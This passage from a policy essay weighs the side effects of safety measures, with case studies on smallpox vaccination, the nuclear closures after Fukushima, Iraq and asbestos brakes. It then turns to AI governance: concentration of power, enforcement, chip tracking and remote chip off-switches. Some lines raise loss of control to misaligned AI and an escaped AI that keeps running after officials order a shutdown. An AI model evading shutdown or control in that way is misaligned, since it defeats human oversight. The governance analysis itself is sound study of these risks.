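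Britain's decision to end routine smallpox vaccination of infants turned out well. Hansard's *Smallpox vaccinations* lists five reported deaths after vaccination between 1970 and November 1979, two of them in 1970. After the policy changed, smallpox killed three people in Britain, in 1973 and 1978, all following escapes from research laboratories. All three were adults, so routine infant vaccination would probably not have saved them. If the disease had returned, the government could have resumed vaccination.

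Changing the vaccine could also reduce the harm. Dutch doctors switched to a milder strain of the virus in 1963, and brain disease among vaccinated infants fell from about 38 cases per million to 11. Britain already used that strain, so it had more to gain from giving fewer vaccinations than from improving the vaccine.

### Nuclear closures after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Germany responded by closing 8 of its 17 reactors that year and setting closing dates for the rest, the last of which shut in April 2023. Japan stopped its reactors for inspection and was slow to restart them, so none ran between September 2013 and August 2015. Both countries were targeting the risk of another accident. Their measures created countervailing risks by increasing the use of coal and gas and raising electricity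 prices.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) used hourly data on German power plants to estimate how each would have run without the nuclear closures. They concluded that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the social cost at $12 billion a year, most of it from these deaths. The version they published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion.

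After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power plants, and the price of electricity rose by as much as 38% in some regions. People used less heating, which Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) estimated caused about 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather in 21 large cities from 2011 to 2014. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later found that government campaigns to save electricity had led people to use less air conditioning, and that more people died on very hot days as a result.

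Neidell and colleagues point out that higher prices killed more people than the accident itself. That comparison doesn't show whether the closures were a mistake, because closing reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The deaths from higher prices should instead be compared with the deaths that the closures prevented by averting future accidents.

By 2011, nuclear power stations had had three major accidents in roughly 15,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, ten German reactors would have had about one chance in 500 of a major accident each year. An accident would therefore have to kill about 550,000 people for the expected toll to equal 1,100 deaths a year. Most estimates for Chernobyl, the worst accident so far, range from a few thousand to several tens of thousands of eventual deaths.

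Supporters of the closures can object that this counts only deaths. A large accident can also make a region uninhabitable, and evacuation is itself dangerous. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath. Naoto Kan, the prime minister at the time, later said that in the worst case his government might have had to evacuate up to 50 million people. Japan also has far more earthquakes than Germany, so its reactors may have been more dangerous than the world average suggests. These are good reasons to give accidents more weight, but the weight would have to be very large to justify Germany's closures.

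The other main dispute is about what would have happened without the 2011 decision. The wind and solar power Germany built after 2011 eventually made up for the lost nuclear output, and coal use fell as well, so defenders of the policy conclude that renewables replaced nuclear power. Critics reply that if the reactors had stayed open, the same wind and solar plants could have replaced coal sooner. The critics are right to ask what would have happened with the reactors open, but they assume that Germans would have paid for as much renewable power in that case. The 2011 decision also looks much less drastic when compared with an earlier law, under which the reactors were due to close by about 2022 until the government extended their lives in late 2010.

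Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) reached a much larger estimate with a different comparison. They calculated that Germany and Japan could have prevented about 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal power instead of nuclear. They estimated what a better policy would have achieved, so their figure includes more than the deaths caused by the closures.

Death certificates don't list reactor closures as a cause of death, so economists had to infer the deaths from statistical models. Most of the estimates appeared about eight years after the decisions to close reactors, and they seem to have had little influence on policy. Germany kept its last three reactors open for an extra three and a half months because of the 2022 energy crisis, then closed them. Japan had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2024, mainly out of concern about energy supplies, prices and carbon emissions.

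### The Iraq war as a precaution

Governments can also take precautions with military force. In September 2002 the United States adopted a security strategy that called for action against grave threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. In "Precaution Against Terrorism" (2006), Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener argue that this strategy amounted to the precautionary principle. The same government generally rejected that principle in environmental policy.

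The target risk of the 2003 invasion of Iraq was that Saddam Hussein would use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or give them to terrorists. President George W. Bush said the country could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. This put the burden on Iraq to prove that it had no such weapons, which is hard for any government and harder for one with a record of deceiving inspectors. The United States and its allies invaded in March. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the Americans had set up to look for the weapons, reported that Iraq had no stockpiles. It also concluded that Saddam hoped to resume his programmes once sanctions ended, so the target risk was probably not zero.

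The war killed about 4,500 American soldiers and a much larger, disputed number of Iraqis. A survey by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization estimated 151,000 violent deaths by June 2006. Another survey, published in *The Lancet*, estimated about 600,000 for almost the same period.

Stern and Wiener also discuss how such a war could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. It might help terrorists recruit, let looters take weapons, or draw troops and attention away from other threats. Other hostile governments might decide they needed nuclear weapons to avoid being invaded themselves. Some of this happened. American intelligence agencies judged in 2006 that the war was helping jihadists recruit, and the group that became Islamic State grew out of the insurgency. Supporters of the war can point to the removal of a brutal dictator and to Libya's decision in December 2003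 to give up its weapons programmes, though historians disagree about how much the invasion influenced that decision.

Stern and Wiener want officials to weigh the full consequences of counterterrorism measures beforehand, as American agencies already do for major regulations, but they don't conclude that governments should always wait for proof. In Iraq, the American government could also have learned more before deciding. United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002 and made about 700 inspections by the following March without finding stockpiles. The American government replied that Iraq cooperated only under threat of invasion, and that it could not keep an army waiting in the Gulf indefinitely. Waiting a few more months would still have been a small burden compared with the war, and the invasion could no longer be undone when the Iraq Survey Group reported.

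### The asbestos ban and the brakes that were supposed to fail

The side effects in the cases so far were real, although people dispute their size. Opponents of the American asbestos ban, however, predicted a side effect that probably never appeared on the scale they feared.

Asbestos fibres cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in stages by 1997. It expected the rule to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future deaths, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban. The judges held that the agency had not shown, as the law then required, that milder rules would be inadequate.

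The court also objected that the EPA had not properly studied the substitutes. Brakes mattered most because they accounted for more than 102 of the 148 lives. The judges praised the EPA's work on brakes and said they would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban. But engineers commissioned by the EPA had warned that cars with other brake linings might skid more, and that the extra road deaths could outweigh the lives saved from cancer. The EPA had not examined this danger, and the judges would not let it ban asbestos brakes until it did.

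Carmakers soon gave up asbestos brakes anyway, partly for fear of lawsuits, and by the late 1990s nearly all new American cars had other linings. Deaths on American roads fell from about 1.9 per 100 million miles in 1991 to about 1.1 in 2014. The decline rules out a disaster but is weak evidence about a smaller effect, since the 102 lives were spread over more than a decade and about 40,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. Federal brake tests are better evidence, because new cars had to stop within a set distance whatever their linings were made of, and manufacturers met the standard without asbestos. The danger was more plausible for old cars designed around asbestos linings, but no wave of brake failures came to light in those cars either.

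The new brakes had a different side effect from the one the court had feared. Many of the new linings contained copper, which wore off as dust, washed into streams and harmed fish. In 2010 California and Washington passed laws to remove nearly all copper from brake pads.

Congress dropped the requirement to choose the least burdensome rule in 2016. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported, and the ban covered replacement brakes. Industry groups challenged it in court. In 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan within weeks. The earlier court ruling had delayed a national ban by more than thirty years. The delay probably led to fewer deaths than the EPA's 1989 prediction implied, because American asbestos use fell by more than 90% in the two decades after the ruling.

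The judges were right that the EPA should have studied substitute brakes. But a plausible side effect that nobody had measured helped stop a rule with well-studied benefits. The EPA could have tested the substitutes, or allowed asbestos only in vehicles that failed brake tests without it.

### How many claimed tradeoffs are real?

In *The precautionary principle and risk‐risk tradeoffs* (2008), Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner reviewed cases from the environmental and health literature that are commonly cited as tradeoffs, and concluded that only a small number really were. In some cases the new risk did not exist or never materialised. In many others, a safer alternative was already available when officials made the decision, and they could have found it by looking for one or consulting the people affected. The three researchers conclude that worries about tradeoffs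 are not a good argument against precaution.

Graham and Wiener (2008) replied in a comment under the same title, and Hansen and Tickner (2008) responded in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*. They disagree partly about what counts as a tradeoff. If a safer alternative was available, Hansen and colleagues attribute the harm to a poor choice rather than a tradeoff. Graham and Wiener argue that their method is meant to prevent such choices, and that avoidable harms are still harms. For example, airbags killed children even though gentler ones were technically possible in the early 1990s.

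Wiener had also conceded in 1998 that he listed his examples to show how common tradeoffs were, that he could not vouch for each one, and that some were "no doubt exaggerated." Hansen and colleagues gave good reason to take this warning seriously. Their finding matters most when opponents use a possible side effect as a reason to do nothing, as the asbestos manufacturers did, and less when someone wants to design a better rule. On that task the two sides largely agree, since both want officials to look for side effects and safer alternatives before they act.

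The finding doesn't show how often safety measures backfire in general, because the sample consisted of claims that people had chosen to make and would miss any side effect that nobody had noticed. The five cases in this section are no more representative, since they are well known because something went wrong or someone said it would.

### What made harms correctable

Conditions for learning from airbag deaths were close to ideal. Each death happened within a second of its cause, in a crash that should have been minor, and investigators could examine the car. One agency was responsible for both the lives saved and the lives lost. Engineers could make gentler bags, and parents could move their children to the back seat at no cost. Even so, four years passed between the first confirmed death of a child and the rule that allowed weaker bags, and airbags killed 39 children from 1993 to 1996.

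Britain had some of the same advantages when it decided to stop smallpox vaccination. Doctors could usually link a death to a recent vaccination, although they didn't know how many people had been vaccinated. Instead of vaccinating, the government was ready to contain outbreaks as they arose. Because it could resume vaccination, it didn't need to be certain that stopping was right.

The people who died because of the nuclear closures could not be individually counted. Closing coal plants first would have been a better policy in either country, but voters had seen the wreck at Fukushima and could not tell which deaths coal smoke had caused. In Iraq the evidence came quickly and many of the dead were identified, but it came too late to help because the government had already taken the decisive step.

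Some harms from AI safety measures could be observed and corrected, as in the airbag and smallpox cases but not the Iraq case. If a licensing rule drives small companies out of business or holds up useful products, officials can count the companies and the delays, and then change the rule. They would have no series of small cases to learn from if a government used emergency powers over AI to entrench itself, or if an attack on a data centre started a nuclear war. A dictatorship could also stop anyone from counting its victims. Loss of control to misaligned AI could be just as final, so regulators may lack feedback both on the worst harms of safety measures and on the catastrophe those measures are meant to prevent.

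A better design could still help against a one-time harm, but people would have to choose it before the first failure, using the sort of evidence that airbag engineers had in the 1970s. Those engineers had technical warnings and the death of one child in a small trial. That evidence pointed to the right danger, but carmakers still put powerful airbags in millions of cars.

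## Concentrated political control

A law that stops dangerous AI projects has to give somebody the power to find them and shut them down. Whoever holds this power might use it for other purposes, or keep it after the danger has passed. The worst case would be lock-in, such as a dictatorship that nobody could remove. How likely this is depends on how much power a measure requires, and on whether the institution that holds it also owns the most capable AI.

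### From restraint to coercion

If one company pauses and its rivals do not, they take the lead and the danger remains. Supporters of capability restraint therefore want rules that bind everyone able to build a dangerous system. Large data centres are hard to hide, but training methods keep improving, so a hidden project with few chips could eventually catch up.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) estimates how long a project with less compute would take to catch up with a paused leader. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and he broadly supports restraint. He starts from a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about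 four and a half. A pause might slow these efficiency gains by leaving fewer people and chips to work on them, but AI systems that do research could speed them up. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the project with a tenth of the compute would need only about 15 months.

A short pause could rely on monitoring chips and data centres, while a long one would also require searching for forbidden research. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use controls on compute to hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years. He finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research worldwide much more frightening than those controls.

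Inspectors also need a way to act on what they find. A company that breaks a national law faces fines, and the police if it resists. If a state expels the inspectors, other states can apply sanctions, but they may eventually have to threaten cyberattacks or bombing. Carlsmith mentions building approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that a state could not protect them if it broke the agreement.

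The force needed to enforce an agreement to slow AI development depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country rushes ahead, but only 10% if it and its rival both go slowly. A government that believed these numbers would have little reason to cheat as long as its rival held back, but one that thought the danger was imaginary might cheat anyway, and the enforcers would need enough power to stop it.

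A president could fill such an enforcement body with loyal supporters and turn it against opponents. The body could also outlast its purpose even if nobody had bad intentions, because it is hard to prove that no secret AI project exists. Officials could therefore sincerely keep believing they need their powers.

### Approving AI without owning it

The danger is greater at some levels of control than at others.

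| | Domestic regulator | International body | Single project or dominant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it decides** | Whether companies in one country may train or release a model | Whether states and their companies may do so | Whether anyone else may do so |
| **Who owns the most capable AI** | Competing companies | Competing companies or states | The institution itself |
| **Who could resist abuse** | Courts, legislators, voters, companies and other countries | Member states strong enough to refuse | Possibly nobody |

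Carlsmith worries least about the domestic regulator, because a body can approve AI systems without controlling any. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them, and the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines without making them. Companies in both industries still compete and experiment. An AI company could send the regulator a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that its next step is safe. The regulator's staff would have to be neutral and keep the company's secrets from its competitors. Companies could go on building AI under supervision, as aircraft makers do. This is a reply to critics who say that restraint implies centralisation because people have to build AI to learn how to make it safe.

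The power to refuse permission is still open to abuse. In 1972 President Nixon said on tape that the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate burglary, would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months several groups, some with ties to Nixon, tried to take over the licences of the Post's two stations in Florida. The Post kept both stations, but the challenges cost it money and its share price fell. A government could similarly delay an AI model's release until the company changed how the model answered political questions.

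Carlsmith replies that governments already have this sort of power over new technologies. The reply is fair if the regulator has narrow duties and an independent court hears appeals. But millions of people get news and advice from AI systems, so a government would have more reason to interfere with them than with aircraft.

Separating approval from ownership is much harder between rival states such as the United States and China, because no trusted neutral party has authority over them as a government does over competing companies. Suppose an American company submitted its safety case to an international body. The body's staff might need to see the training methods that give the company its lead. If some of the staff came from China or secretly worked for it, the American government would assume that the methods would leak. If each country suspected the other of running a hidden project,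 it would also expect any leaked method to speed that project up.

The two countries could share their methods openly, but the one ahead would have to give up its lead. They could also ban further development, with no process for approving safe systems. Inspectors would then have no safety cases to read, but nobody could proceed even after researchers had solved the safety problem, and Carlsmith doubts such a ban would last for decades. He suggests AI-assisted checks or more neutral evaluators might help. The International Atomic Energy Agency partly avoids this difficulty with nuclear power, because its inspectors can account for uranium without seeing the design of a bomb. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but that would not be enough to judge whether a model is safe.

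A single coalition could avoid leaks by imposing limits on its rivals and approving only its own projects. It would then own the strongest AI and bar everyone else from building it. Carlsmith calls this combination one of his central concerns, particularly if the coalition enforces the limits through military dominance, and he includes coalitions of democracies in that concern.

### Should there be one Western project?

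Some proposals would deliberately merge approval and ownership. In late 2024, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, examined the case for a single Western project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The American government would create it by merging the existing projects or closing all but the leading one. Davidson and Hadshar compare this with having several regulated projects.

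The clearest benefit is that Western companies would no longer race one another, although teams inside the project might still compete. This benefit would be smaller if good regulation could slow the companies anyway. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have reasons to criticise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

Centralising AI development could help or hurt the US in its race with China. Combining all the Western compute might increase the American lead and leave more time for caution. But China might centralise its own work in response, and a large official project might be slower and less inventive than private companies. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, politicians might also find it hard to slow down at the crucial moment.

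It is similarly uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and could draw on the government's best defences, but it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and perhaps sooner. The government could instead require strong security from several companies.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one competitor, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice if it did something wrong. Without rivals to keep up with, it could keep its best systems for itself instead of having to sell them. The project would also work more closely with the president and other senior officials than any one of several companies could. A small group inside the project or the government would then find it easier to stage a coup.

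The two researchers conclude that centralisation is probably harmful on balance because of this risk, but they are very uncertain. They think anyone who is very confident that centralisation would be good is mistaken. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%. Suppose a single project would cut that chance by a fifth but add three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% would expect the project to remove one point of risk and add three, while someone who puts it at 50% would expect it to remove ten and add three. However, Davidson and Hadshar doubt that centralisation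 would reduce the risk from misalignment much, because they expect China to race harder, so someone with a much higher estimate of that risk could still agree with them.

Davidson and Hadshar dispute the view that rising training costs make a single project inevitable. They argue that high costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one, since two companies can both profit if AGI earns more than twice its development cost. Governments can also get what they need for national security through contracts, as they do with weapons makers.

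A single project could be designed to hold less power. It might carry out only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Davidson and Hadshar consider such safeguards weaker than real competition, because a company that stops selling good products loses customers, whereas a monopoly can change its policy. They have not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks.

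In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Hadshar was still sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI and of putting all development into one international institution. She preferred a model based on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. An international body would set the terms and hire several competing developers. This would keep approval and ownership partly separate, though the participating governments would still have to trust the body with their developers' secrets.

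### World government and permanent tyranny

People argued about the political dangers of preventing catastrophe long before anyone drafted rules for frontier AI. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Caplan explained on the blog Econlib (2005) that he started from the fact that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its citizens return to fairly normal lives after Mao died.

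Caplan thought that a totalitarian regime could last only if each generation of leaders found successors who still believed in it. Contact with freer countries weakens that belief, but a regime that shuts out foreign influence risks falling behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders with little risk. Caplan concluded that the main political danger was movement towards world government, and the main technological danger was anything that made succession easier.

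In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. In the chapter, he raised this to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number did not fall. He admitted that these figures involved guesswork. If they are right, and if the two outcomes are again treated as equally bad, creating a world government to prevent an AI catastrophe would reduce total risk only if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by roughly 25 percentage points.

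Most plans for AI would require much less than a world government, and an agency that inspects data centres would pose a smaller risk. Caplan's warning that unification might be "the greater threat" also reflected his view of the other dangers. He said at the time that nuclear war was the only risk in the book that gave him pause, although the book also covered AI. Someone who takes misalignment more seriously could accept his account of tyranny and still favour a strong treaty.

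80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses a very simple calculation to reach a lower estimate, a chance below 1% that a totalitarian regime will emerge, dominate much of the world and entrench itself indefinitely. The article still treats the danger as serious because advanced AI could remove the foreign rivals, domestic resistance and succession problems that have ended past totalitarian regimes. It also agrees with Caplan that totalitarians might take over an institution that others had built to manage global risks.

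Defenders of separate states also value them as places of refuge. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving abroad. Hughes (2008), however, complained in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* of a libertarian bias among people who study catastrophes, and answered their warnings about government by saying that anarchy has risks too.

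"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Bostrom, 2019) develops this second argument. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been harmless or useful, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His best-known example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, no punishment would deter enough of them.

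The hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the gravest crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have many different motives. Leaving this condition would require preventive policing able to intercept almost any attack by an individual, and global governance strong enough to stop states from using destructive technology themselves or neglecting to police it.

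Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers examine anything it reports. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He also describes how it could help a despot suppress rebellion. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology captured it, there might be no other country left to show that things could be better.

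Bostrom does not judge whether these powers would be good overall, though readers sometimes take the paper as a call for mass surveillance. He claims only that the hypothesis is one reason in favour of such powers, and a stronger reason the more probable the hypothesis is. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but doubts that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks, and suspects that there are other solutions.

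Rivalry between states matters to both Caplan and Bostrom because it can bring down a tyranny but can also prevent agreement on a shared danger. Controlling frontier AI doesn't yet require anything like the panopticon, because training it takes large data centres that ordinary people do not have. If someone discovered how to train a dangerous system on a few computers, AI would come much closer to Bostrom's easy bomb, and a government determined to prevent such training would have to watch far more people.

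### Power without restraint

AI could also concentrate power if nobody restrained it. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar described how a few companies or governments might pull ahead of everyone else. Today, anyone who wants to run a huge company or stage a coup needs thousands of people to cooperate, and many of them can refuse. A small group with millions of AI workers might not need them. If AI also did most paid work, governments could collect their revenue from AI companies and depend less on ordinary taxpayers. Elections might continue while a few people made the important decisions.

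Only the concentration that restraint adds therefore counts as a risk of restraint. A light domestic rule might add little concentration or even reduce it, because rules can also limit the leading company. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring that company to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, so that it could not keep a large advantage. A single project could add much more concentration, because it would remove the remaining competitors.

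Slower development would also give legislatures and courts more time to adapt. Carlsmith makes this argument but adds that delay is a less reliable remedy for concentrated power than for misalignment. Technical knowledge about safety seldom gets worse during a pause, but the political situation might. A government could use two extra years to write better laws, but it could also use them to put its supporters in charge of the agency that enforces the pause.

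### Safeguards that might survive an emergency

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, setting end dates for special powers and requiring transparency. These safeguards matter most during an emergency, when governments have the strongest reasons to set them aside. If an AI system attacked hospitals or power grids, for example, few politicians would want to vote against an agency that promised to prevent another attack.

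A sunset clause makes a power expire unless the legislature renews it. In 2001 the United States Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an end date. Congress had to reconsider them, but made 14 permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020. Sunset clauses offer even less protection once a government controls the legislature. The 1933 act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament had a four-year limit, but a one-party parliament renewed it.

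Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension requires a simple majority, and any later one requires 60%. A similar rule could apply to powers to seize data centres or search without a warrant. It would not suit the basic safety rules, because dangerous development could resume on the day they expired. Legislators could make the ordinary licensing law permanent and put end dates only on the emergency powers.

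Divided oversight works badly if officials can bypass it. A 1978 American law required officials to get a special court's approval for national security wiretaps, but after the attacks of September 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised some without it. Bostrom proposes a stronger version, in which a surveillance system would not operate without permission from several independent parties, and each official would see only the information they needed. Nielsen is hopeful about such designs because most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, which leaves plenty of room to improve them.

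If a halt needs approval from several parties, it may come too late to stop an escaping AI, and any of them may refuse for selfish reasons. One compromise would let a single authority order a halt for a few days but require several others to agree to extend it. This would protect better against entrenchment than against a sudden coup, which might need only a few days.

Legislative control depends on whether officials obey the legislature. A 1976 US law let Congress end a national emergency without the president's consent. The Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes of this kind unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end an emergency if the president objects. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

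In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late one evening and sent soldiers into the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 members had voted unanimously to end martial law, and he gave way before dawn. The constitution required him to obey a simple majority, and many of the soldiers had been slow to use force. A legislature could not count on that reluctance if the security forces were obedient machines. Hadshar proposes giving legislatures, courts and journalists access to frontier AI so that they could at least keep up with the executive.

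Most of these safeguards rely on courts and elections that an international body would not have. Member countries could still protect themselves by keeping the right to leave, but a country could also leave to build the AI that the agreement prohibits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

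## Control of chips and data centres

Limits on AI are easiest to enforce through computing power, because inspectors can find chips and governments can withhold them if necessary. People can copy data, training methods and model weights at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that only very expensive factories can make.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large data centres are visible, that officials can count the chips and calculate their computing capacity, that sellers can refuse a customer, and that there are few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips.

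Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 fewer than one chip in 400,000 was a high-end AI chip for data centres, so a government could in principle monitor all of these chips without monitoring anybody's phone or laptop. But the dangers to privacy and political freedom that they warn about depend on whether a government monitors the chips, decides who gets them or switches them off.

### Monitoring and the records it creates

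The simplest kind of monitoring relies on records. A government can require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report customers who buy very large amounts, and it can keep a registry of who owns each advanced chip. But a registry goes out of date when somebody smuggles chips abroad. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the US agency that enforces export controls has too few resources to stop the smuggling. Recent proposals would therefore use the chips themselves to help verify their location.

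IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours checking a chip's location by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A chip that passes this test with a server in Singapore cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner, so the method is harder to fool than GPS, though less precise. Someone who extracted the secret key could still use another device to answer in the chip's place.

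CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that timed signals backed by physical inspections would be the best way to verify where chips are. The cost would be manageable but not trivial. The system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, though CSET thinks its serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

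Any such system is limited because a chip's location reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or be used by an intermediary with ties to China. To tell these uses apart, a regulator would need records of customers and perhaps of what they were computing.

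Such records would be valuable to thieves. A rival company could use them to learn how much computation it would need to copy a model, and a foreign military could use them to find important data centres. Sastry and colleagues worry that leaks would also make developers trust one another less and race harder. A similar theft came to light in 2024, when American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. A stolen registry of chip locations would do much less damage than a stolen full record of everyone's work, so a regulator has good reason to collect only what it needs.

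Congress is considering location checks to enforce export controls. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department accept periodic on-site audits instead of timed signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that smugglers will move the chips first unless the audits are a surprise.

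The chip industry has been less united than its public statements suggest. In March 2026 its American trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said in November that representatives of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips, which already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

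### Rationing an essential resource

A government could also decide who gets compute. Sastry and colleagues describe how officials could direct it towards beneficial research, share it between countries or use it to change the overall pace of AI progress. Export controls already do some of this. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China case by case, but not the more powerful Blackwell generation. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed stronger restrictions (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott's approval was the last needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, one of which would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months.

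The more people depend on AI, the more power officials gain by choosing who may run it. An official could give a friendly company all the compute it requests and keep a critical newspaper waiting. The newspaper would struggle to prove that the decision was political, because there is rarely enough compute for everyone. In 1972 the Indian government, which rationed imported newsprint, limited newspapers to ten pages. It presented this as a fair way to share scarce paper, but the Supreme Court struck the limit down that year as a restriction on free speech.

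Governments may also sell permission to export chips, which raises money but does not make the chips any safer. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences.

Companies already ration compute through their prices and choice of customers, though Sastry and colleagues see little sign that cloud companies have so far used their position for political ends. A uniform rule, such as a ban on every training run above a certain size, would give officials much less discretion than a system in which they approve each customer's share of compute.

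### Switches that other people could use

Remote enforcement would let someone stop a chip after its sale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a small extra processor on the chip that needs a continually renewed certificate, a digital permit that only the holder of a secret key can issue. If nobody renews the certificate, the chip stops.

If the permit lasts an hour, officials can halt a dangerous project almost at once, but a fault at the issuing office could also stop chips that banks and hospitals depend on. If it lasts a month, a day's fault would do little harm, but an AI system that had escaped control might keep running for weeks after officials ordered it shut down.

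A chip's owner might also try to disable the lock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate locks into each chip, so that the owner would have to defeat every one without damaging the chip. Each lock would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022.

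This makes it harder for the owner to tamper with the lock, but whoever issues the permits could still abuse that power, and a stronger lock would, if anything, make the abuse harder to escape. On the night in June 1975 when Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in India, officials cut off the electricity to newspaper presses in Delhi. A government that controlled permits for chips could similarly shut down a single company's chips, and could do so remotely.

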